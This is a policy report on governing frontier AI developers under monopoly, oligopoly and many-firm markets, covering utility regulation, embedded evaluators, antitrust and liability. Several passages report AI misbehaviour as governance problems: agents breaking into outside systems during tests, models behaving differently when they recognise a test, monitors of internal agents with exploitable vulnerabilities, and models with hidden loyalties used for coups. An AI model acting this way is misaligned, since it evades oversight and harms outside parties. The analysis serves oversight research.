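Vipra and Korinek proposed utility-style regulation, in which regulators would keep prices reasonable and make sure every customer could buy access on equal terms. Regulators would also set minimum standards for safety, privacy, reliability and compatibility with other companies' products.

In traditional American utility regulation, a state commission decides how much revenue a company may collect:

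R = O + D + rB

O is operating costs, D is depreciation, B is the value of the company's plant, and r is the return it may earn on that plant. Safety testing would count as an operating cost for an AI monopoly, so if the commission ordered more tests, the company could recover the cost through its prices. It would then have much less reason to skimp on precautions that customers never see.

The same formula also rewards building too much. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that a utility gains from excess investment whenever its permitted return is higher than its cost of capital. If investors require 8% and the commission allows 10%, every extra $10 billion of data centres brings in $200 million a year of extra profit. People who think AI is developing too fast are unlikely to want to reward the monopolist for adding computing power. Britain instead capped the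 prices of its privatised utilities and let them keep whatever they saved. A price cap removes the incentive to overbuild, but it would also let an AI company profit from dismissing its safety staff.

Price regulation would also be slow, since rate cases often take most of a year and a frontier model is out of date by then. Minimum safety standards look more useful, though they are harder to write for AI than for electricity, because a commission can count the minutes of blackouts but has no comparable measure of how likely a model is to deceive its users.

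### Licences, separation and public ownership

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it acts. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. A licence for the whole company would be nearly impossible to revoke, for the reasons above. Separate licences for each large training run and each release would work better, because a refusal would deprive customers of an improvement rather than a service they rely on. The system would have to cover models that the company uses only internally. It could also entrench the monopoly if newcomers couldn't afford the application.

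Structural separation bars a company from owning certain businesses at different stages of production. The United States did this to AT&T in 1984, splitting its local telephone monopolies from its long-distance business. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could sell its model but not legal software built on it, so legal software companies such as Spellbook wouldn't have to compete with their own supplier. The usual purpose is to protect competition, but independent customers might also report a model's failures sooner than a developer's own subsidiaries would. Separation wouldn't restrict how the developer uses its models in its own research, which may be the greater danger. It would also be hard to enforce, since a general model can draft a contract without separate legal software.

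With public ownership, the government buys the developer or builds its own. This removes investors' demands for profit, but the government then has to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted to split it up in 1974. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones were more likely to violate clean-air and drinking-water laws and less likely to be penalized when they did. A publicly owned AI developer would therefore need an independent regulator at least as much as a private one would.

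### Examiners inside the company

None of these institutions can work if the regulator doesn't know what the company is doing. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing finished models isn't enough. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only its developer is using it, and may behave differently when it recognises a test. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

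In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. The first team, six people from METR, got company equipment and office space in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to remove some sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

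Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The terms for two of the four appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

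| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company can have removed | Some sensitive information | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information |
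| Other limits on publishing | No company veto over conclusions | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight. He credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but concludes that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

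Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant further requests for access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will see at least one internal model but can't tell the public what it finds. This ban would be especially harmful with a dominant developer, which could afford to keep its best model for its own research. Transluce's unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but isn't a public authority.

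### What METR found, and what it couldn't check

METR's earlier work shows how much public documents can leave out. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two, but the unpublished version expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. Readers of the public version couldn't tell how close the company thought it was to its own safety threshold.

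In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on that evidence alone, and accepted it only because later tests also suggested that the risk was very low. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected real use, but METR hasn't verified this.

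These discoveries are useful, but they depended on the companies' cooperation. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment METR published in November, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers whether they rested on redacted evidence. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

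Bank examiners' reports are mostly secret, but their agency can order a bank to change. METR can warn the public but has no power to give Anthropic orders. For a monopoly, the power to give orders probably matters more, since customers who read a warning would have nowhere else to go. Redaction would also be easier to limit, because Anthropic's reason for its redactions, that the information could help other developers, is weaker if no other developer is close to catching up. A law could restrict redaction to material that would help criminals or hostile states.

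### How regulators come to favour the companies they regulate

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because the benefits are concentrated and the costs are spread out. A rule worth $3 billion a year to one AI company might cost 300 million people $10 each. The company would hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone else would notice the rule. A monopolist also keeps the whole benefit of its lobbying, whereas several firms would each be tempted to let the others pay.

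Sometimes capture is simple corruption. In 2021 FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, admitted paying $4.3 million to a future chair of the state's utility commission in return for official favours. More often, regulators grow too close to the companies they regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too many personal ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. During the Anthropic assessment, one METR team member disclosed having received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

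American law bars senior bank examiners from joining a bank they supervised for a year afterward, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. OpenAI's protocols for assessors also include cooling-off periods. Such rules burden examiners more when there is only one frontier developer, because an examiner who wants to keep working on the most advanced models has only one company to join.

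Banking research suggests, however, that regulators' job prospects may not be the main problem. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used a rule under which federal and state examiners take turns inspecting the same American banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. Their leniency seemed to come from concern for the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. An honest AI regulator could likewise go easy on a dominant developer if much of the economy depended on it. Having two agencies take turns inspecting the developer would at least make that leniency visible.

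Examiners can also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems. An AI regulator would need to set deadlines for fixing problems, with automatic penalties for missing them, such as a halt to new training runs.

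Funding is another source of dependence. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company considers pooled or government funding better. A sole developer would have nobody to pool with, but a compulsory fee would still work. American nuclear plants pay most of their regulator's costs, and they can't choose their inspectors or withhold the money.

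### Concentrated power

A dominant developer could be dangerous even if it never had an accident, because its leaders, or the politicians who control it, could use its models to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone trying to seize a country today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops didn't storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, such refusals would no longer be an obstacle.

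Forethought's researchers identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, they could have secret loyalties instilled during training, or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as hacking and military planning. The proposed remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most advanced capabilities. With a single developer, the law would have to require this shared access, because no rival would have similar models with which to detect or resist an attempt.

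Some people nevertheless want Western governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, in one joint project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would need to lead such a project, largely to protect the technology from China. A single project would also end racing among Western companies, so its leaders could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor.

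Hadshar and Davidson weighed these arguments in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024) and tentatively opposed centralising. A merged project might race harder against China, or provoke China into racing harder. It could get better security from the state, but it would be a more attractive target, and governments could help protect several companies instead. They thought the effects on racing and security were unclear, but that centralising would clearly make the concentration of power worse.

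Whether several AI projects are safer than one depends on whether rivals could stop a coup. Suppose the leaders of each project have a 5% chance of attempting one, and an attempt would succeed 60% of the time if there were only one project. The overall risk would then be 3%. With three projects, an attempt is about three times as likely, so the risk is lower only if the other two projects reduce an attempt's chance of success to below 20%. That seems plausible if all three have similar models, but not if one is a year ahead. In that case, having three projects would offer little more protection than having one.

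### Who controls Anthropic

A company can also place checks on its own leaders. Anthropic's S-1 describes an unusually elaborate set. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's shares nor the Class F share entitles its holder to profits.

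Outside investors therefore can't force Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety by outvoting the founders. The trust is supposed to restrain the founders, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it, so the employees could decide the outcome of a serious dispute. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it is suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

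OpenAI's board crisis is a reason to doubt legal powers of this kind. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. If OpenAI had been the only frontier developer, nobody could have made a comparable offer, and the board might have won. But employees would have been just as powerless to stop a reckless board.

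Trustees and directors also rely on managers for information. METR's assessors could inform Anthropic's trust independently, which would probably make both the assessors and the trust more effective. Even then, the public would have no vote in the system, which the company's founders designed.

### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how a government and an important AI supplier can each fear depending on the other. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld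 the Pentagon's designation, two to one. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing in October.

The government feared that a private company could interfere with software the military relied on. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic feared that it would lose any say over dangerous uses of its models once it had handed them over. Both fears are reasonable, because a supplier that can switch off an army's software has unelected power, and a government with unrestricted use of the best AI comes closer to the exclusive access that worries Forethought.

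The Pentagon could use other developers, and Anthropic had many other customers. With only one frontier developer, the government couldn't switch to another, so it would be more tempted to force the company to cooperate or take it over. The developer, knowing the military had no alternative, could demand almost any terms. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be safer in a statute that courts could enforce against both sides than in a contract between them.

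## Safety institutions for a few leading firms

With two to five frontier developers, a regulator can compare them and more credibly threaten to suspend one. The developers can also make safety agreements among themselves, since each has only a few rivals to watch. Five firms form ten pairs, while twenty would form 190. But such a small group could also agree to fix prices.

### When a safety agreement holds

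Suppose several developers promise not to release a model until it has passed a long series of tests, and no court will enforce the promise. Each developer compares what it would gain by cheating with what it would lose once the others responded. Let a be its profit per quarter while everyone complies, d its profit in the quarter when it skips the tests and releases first, and r its profit per quarter after the agreement collapses and everyone races. A dollar of next quarter's profit is worth δ today. Complying beats cheating if

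a/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δr/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (d − a)/(d − r)

δ is less than 1 partly because of interest and partly because there may be no next quarter worth waiting for, for instance if the company fails or a breakthrough settles the contest.

For example, suppose three developers agree to run safety tests and each earns $4 billion a quarter. A developer that skipped the tests would earn $9 billion in the quarter before the others responded, and after that each would earn $2 billion a quarter. The agreement holds if δ, the present value of a dollar earned next quarter, is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. If developers discount the future by 3% a month, δ is 0.97³, or about 0.91, so they comply.

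As the number of members grows, each has a smaller share of the profit to lose, but the gain from cheating stays the same. The table is based on a constant total profit of $12 billion and the assumption that racing halves every member's profit.

| Developers | Lowest δ that works if cheating earns $9 billion | If cheating earns $18 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
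| 20 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

At a δ of 0.91, five developers comply when the prize is $9 billion but not when it is $18 billion, and twenty developers don't comply at either prize. A developer that expects automated research to decide the whole contest has a δ close to zero, so no agreement of this kind would restrain it.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If rivals took a year to notice, a firm that cheated would collect the extra profit all year, and the relevant δ would be 0.97¹², or 0.69, too low even for three firms. Rivals may notice a rushed release within days, but a secret training run could go unnoticed for much longer unless outside assessors work inside each company.

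The punishment in this model is also bad for everybody else, because when one developer skips its tests, the others respond by skipping theirs. A false alarm would have the same result. A better agreement would penalise only the developer that cheated.

### What the Frontier Model Forum lacks

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's main safety body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that every member signed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. If one company discovers a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, it can warn the others to check their own models. The Forum also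 funds research and publishes technical reports, and it testified to Congress in June 2026.

This is useful, but sharing is voluntary, and the Forum doesn't inspect its members or grade their safety. America's nuclear operators went much further when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad one is embarrassing. A bad grade can also raise the plant's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer.

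Nuclear operators have another financial reason to care about the safety of each other's plants. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes every operator contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. AI developers have no such arrangement. If each had to pay for part of the damage caused by a rival's model, it would have a strong reason to report a careless rival.

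INPO also has a regulator behind it, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania peer pressure achieved little until that regulator acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its managers had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

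Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after 1979, but regulation also became stricter, so it's hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Neither INPO nor the regulator caught the corrosion that had eaten most of the way through the reactor lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant by 2002.

An AI version would be harder to run. Reactor operators lose little by showing a visitor how they train their staff, and for INPO's first two decades most of them didn't compete. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. Independent inspectors could compare the companies without passing secrets between them, but they would still need a regulator that could act on a bad grade.

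### What competition law allows

Section 1 of America's Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions.

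| Type of cooperation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety standard | Usually rule of reason, but risky if it shuts out rivals | Usually lawful if the process is open and companies remain free to do otherwise |
| Exchange of information | Low risk for technical warnings, high for prices and release plans | Similar, and sharing future plans can be an infringement in itself |
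| Agreed slowdown | Possibly illegal per se | Article 101 names limits on technical development as an example of what it bans |

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a slowdown is the hardest case because competitors that agree to stop developing and releasing products are restricting output, which courts ordinarily condemn without considering the reasons. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, treating it as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

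Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it, other developers would pause work on similar models, and all would resume after fixing the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal pact carries much more legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work. The commitments and checks that would make a pause effective would also be good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

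European law has a close precedent. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on the size of tanks for AdBlue, a liquid that cleans diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, though they hadn't fixed prices. An agreement to slow AI development would aim to protect the public, which could help it meet the exemption's first two conditions, that it bring technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. But it must also be indispensable and leave substantial competition in place. The last condition would be hard for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to meet, because they have over 84% of the worldwide sector by the French authority's count.

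It is less clear how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, cites an argument that antitrust worries may discourage joint work on unreleased models, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the restriction just as well. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that American companies aren't working together against distillation. Legal uncertainty is a more convincing explanation there, because the companies all have a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

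Firms that cooperate on safety do risk being sued, though. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs call this an agreement made in public, and treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that a slowdown would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

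The complaint contains no internal documents. Several executives have said AI should slow down, but that doesn't prove they agreed to slow it. Even so, the plaintiffs want triple damages, and a company's lawyers may advise against even cooperation they think they could defend, to avoid years in court.

### Exemptions, proposed and refused

American companies used to have official guidelines on collaborating with competitors, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

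The most specific proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks. It would protect two kinds of cooperation:

- Companies could exchange information or help one another in good faith to deal with listed security risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously.
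- They could agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that security was essentially their only purpose. The attorney general could seek to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the House version, lists nine cosponsors from both parties but no action since the bill's introduction on July 23.

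The Trump administration has been hostile to a broader exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for protection that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions.

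Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption too. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published responses from a group the Chamber had consulted, and the most common view was that the agencies should issue guidance instead. The lack of enthusiasm for an exemption is more notable because the Chamber is a business lobby. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

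### How an exemption could shelter a cartel

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request "a ruse". Even sincere developers could profit from an agreed slowdown, because a new model forces rivals to cut prices or offer something better. If Anthropic's rivals had agreed to hold back their new models in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic might have postponed some of the price cuts that cost it about $600 million, even if no one had discussed prices.

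The U.S. Senate bill gives some protection against this by putting the burden of proof on the companies. But its explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets refers only to exchanging information, not to agreed delays. Companies wouldn't have to wait for approval or set an end date, and their notices would stay secret. A customer who suspected a cartel might have to sue without knowing what the companies had told the government.

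Safety standards can also keep out newcomers. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later allowed a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust claim to stand. An AI standard could keep out newcomers without anyone packing a meeting. A required set of tests costing $500 million would add under 3% to Anthropic's research budget but could stop a startup from releasing anything.

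The Defense Production Act offers a more cautious model. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors, as it did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would work, and the agreement expires within five years unless the government renews it. An agreement to slow AI development would need a much shorter limit, perhaps a few months, and public notices that omit only the dangerous details. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

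### Using rivals as a yardstick

A regulator can also make use of several developers without asking them to cooperate. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer considered how to regulate local monopolies when the regulator doesn't know what their costs should be. His answer was to set each firm's price at the average cost of similar firms:

price for firm i = average cost of all the other firms

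A firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings, because its costs don't affect its price. It also can't get a higher price by claiming that its work is unusually expensive.

The same method could reward safety. For example, a regulator might give three developers' agents identical tasks and find 2, 4 and 9 unauthorised actions per million.

| Developer | Rate | Average of the other two | Payment at $10 million per point |
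|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6.5 | Receives $45 million |
| B | 4 | 5.5 | Receives $15 million |
| C | 9 | 3 | Pays $60 million |

C's payment covers the rewards for A and B. B couldn't excuse its result by saying that no one can do better, because A has done better.

But if all three had a rate of 9, nobody would pay anything. The regulator therefore needs a minimum standard as well. The firms are also few enough that they could agree not to improve. And the regulator has to measure the rates itself, since a developer that reported its own rate would gain by not looking for problems.

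In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. A regulator with the full records could learn more by comparing these cases than by studying any one alone. A mistake that several developers made, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet, would call for an industry-wide rule. If one developer took months to notice what another caught in a day, the problem would more likely be the slower developer's monitoring. The number of disclosures means little by itself. A developer that reports four break-ins from 100,000 test runs has one-fifth the rate of a developer that reports one from 5,000. A developer that reports none may not have checked for them.

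This method needs comparable firms. England and Wales have special merger rules for water companies, partly because the regulator judges each company against the others. If one of three frontier AI developers bought another, a regulator could compare each of the two remaining firms only with the other. That is a reason to block a merger even if it wouldn't raise prices.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

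In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying safety rules to certain companies rather than certain models. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development. All of the company's risky work would be subject to duties such as protecting model weights from theft, reporting on internal use of its models, and letting staff raise concerns.

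They argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, because developers can improve a model after training or let it think for longer. Many risks also don't come from any single finished model. A developer may have several unreleased models working together on research, and its security and management affect them all. Bank regulators already take a similar approach, examining how a bank handles risk in general rather than approving every loan.

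Regulating companies by how much they spend on research suits a market with a few big spenders. Anthropic would be far above a threshold of $1 billion a year, while nearly every startup would be below it. Companies could try to avoid the rules by moving research into subsidiaries or partnerships, so a law would have to count the whole group's spending.

The main objection is that company size is also a poor guide to danger. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, concluded that thresholds based on a developer's general traits are mostly undesirable. A company with few employees can build a powerful model, while a huge company may use AI only for routine tasks such as sorting invoices. Spending on AI research is a better measure than headcount, but it misses a small company that cheaply copies a large one. A regulator could keep the duties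 for big spenders and add a capability test to cover companies that spend little but have powerful models.

### When an outsider catches up

All of these institutions work less well if a capable developer stays outside them. In the earlier example with three developers, suppose an outsider takes enough of their business that each earns $2.5 billion from complying instead of $4 billion, while the other amounts stay the same. The lowest δ that sustains the agreement then rises from 0.71 to 0.93. The developers' δ is still 0.91, so the agreement collapses even though none of them has become less patient.

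The developer outside a pause agreement may well be Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by an average of seven months, so a three-month American pause would cut that lead to about four months if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. The loss might be smaller, because followers progress partly by copying the leaders and would have less to copy. An agreement could let its members resume work once an outsider came within, say, two months of them. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would also give members a reason to exaggerate the outsider's progress whenever they wanted to end the pause.

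An American antitrust exemption can't make DeepSeek join a pause, and it wouldn't protect Anthropic from an EU antitrust fine. An industry body has even less power over outsiders. A nuclear operator in a dispute with INPO would still need a government licence to run its reactor, but an AI developer can ignore the Frontier Model Forum and keep training models.

Regulators can still compare models, at least when the weights are open. A regulator can download an open-weight model without the developer's permission and run the same tests on it as on Claude or ChatGPT. But it couldn't see how the developer trained the model or what the company uses internally, and it might have no way to collect a fine.

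Entity-based rules can reach a foreign company that wants to sell in the regulator's country, because the government can bar sales by companies that don't comply. The rules do little to control model weights that anyone can download. A follower may also stay below the spending threshold, because learning from a leader's model costs far less than being the first to build one. A threshold low enough to include every such follower would cover dozens of developers, and a regulator couldn't inspect them all as closely as it could inspect three.

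## Safety institutions for many developers

A regulator with dozens of developers can't rely on knowing each of them well. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, and most of the newcomers published their models' weights. Few of the 85 are near the frontier, but followers have usually caught up with a given capability within months. Once many developers have models that could do serious harm, safety depends on institutions that work without a list of firms, such as insurance, private inspection and controls on chips.

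### How much AI use is already open

This market already exists on some platforms. The best monthly figures come from Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway connects apps to many developers' models.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| Latest report, October | over 70% | – |

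Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports the figures up to July, Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) reports the August ones, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports the last ones.

Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line, so they probably switch to cheap models sooner than most businesses. In Menlo's survey, open models accounted for only 19% of American enterprises' tokens. On the other hand, Vercel's July figures counted only four developers as open-weight, all of them Chinese, which leaves out Meta and Alibaba. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese companies built seven of the eight. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but OpenRouter's rankings are public. None of these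 counts includes models that people run on their own machines.

Open models handle anywhere from a fifth to more than two-thirds of tokens, depending on whose traffic one measures. For some dangers this share does not matter, because a criminal needs to download a model only once.

### What stops working

METR's assessment of Anthropic took 27.5 staff-weeks. Reviewing all 47 language-model developers in the OECD's April count to the same depth would take about 1,300 staff-weeks, or 28 people working for a year. A government could afford that but would struggle to hire the people, and it would have to repeat the work several times a year as new models came out. The bigger obstacle is that many of the developers are abroad and don't have to give reviewers access.

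Voluntary agreements get harder to sustain with every extra member, and they also suffer from free riding. With fifty members, a small developer can reasonably assume that the others will stay careful even if it doesn't.

The least careful developer then sets the level of protection against misuse. Suppose each developer's safeguards have a strength between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. A criminal who can choose among n developers will pick the weakest, and the average strength of the weakest is

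100/(n + 1)

or 50 with one developer, 25 with three and about 2 with 47. Making good developers even better wouldn't change this. Open-weight models start near the bottom of the scale, because, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out, users can often remove their safeguards easily.

### Liability, and developers too small to pay

Liability law makes whoever causes harm pay for it, so the government doesn't have to know in advance who that will be. In theory a developer that expects to pay for all the damage it does will take every precaution that is worth its cost. In practice it can't pay more than it has. Let A be its assets, H the harm, and x the cost of a precaution that lowers the chance of harm from p₀ to p₁. The developer gains from the precaution only if

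(p₀ − p₁) × (A or H, whichever is smaller) > x

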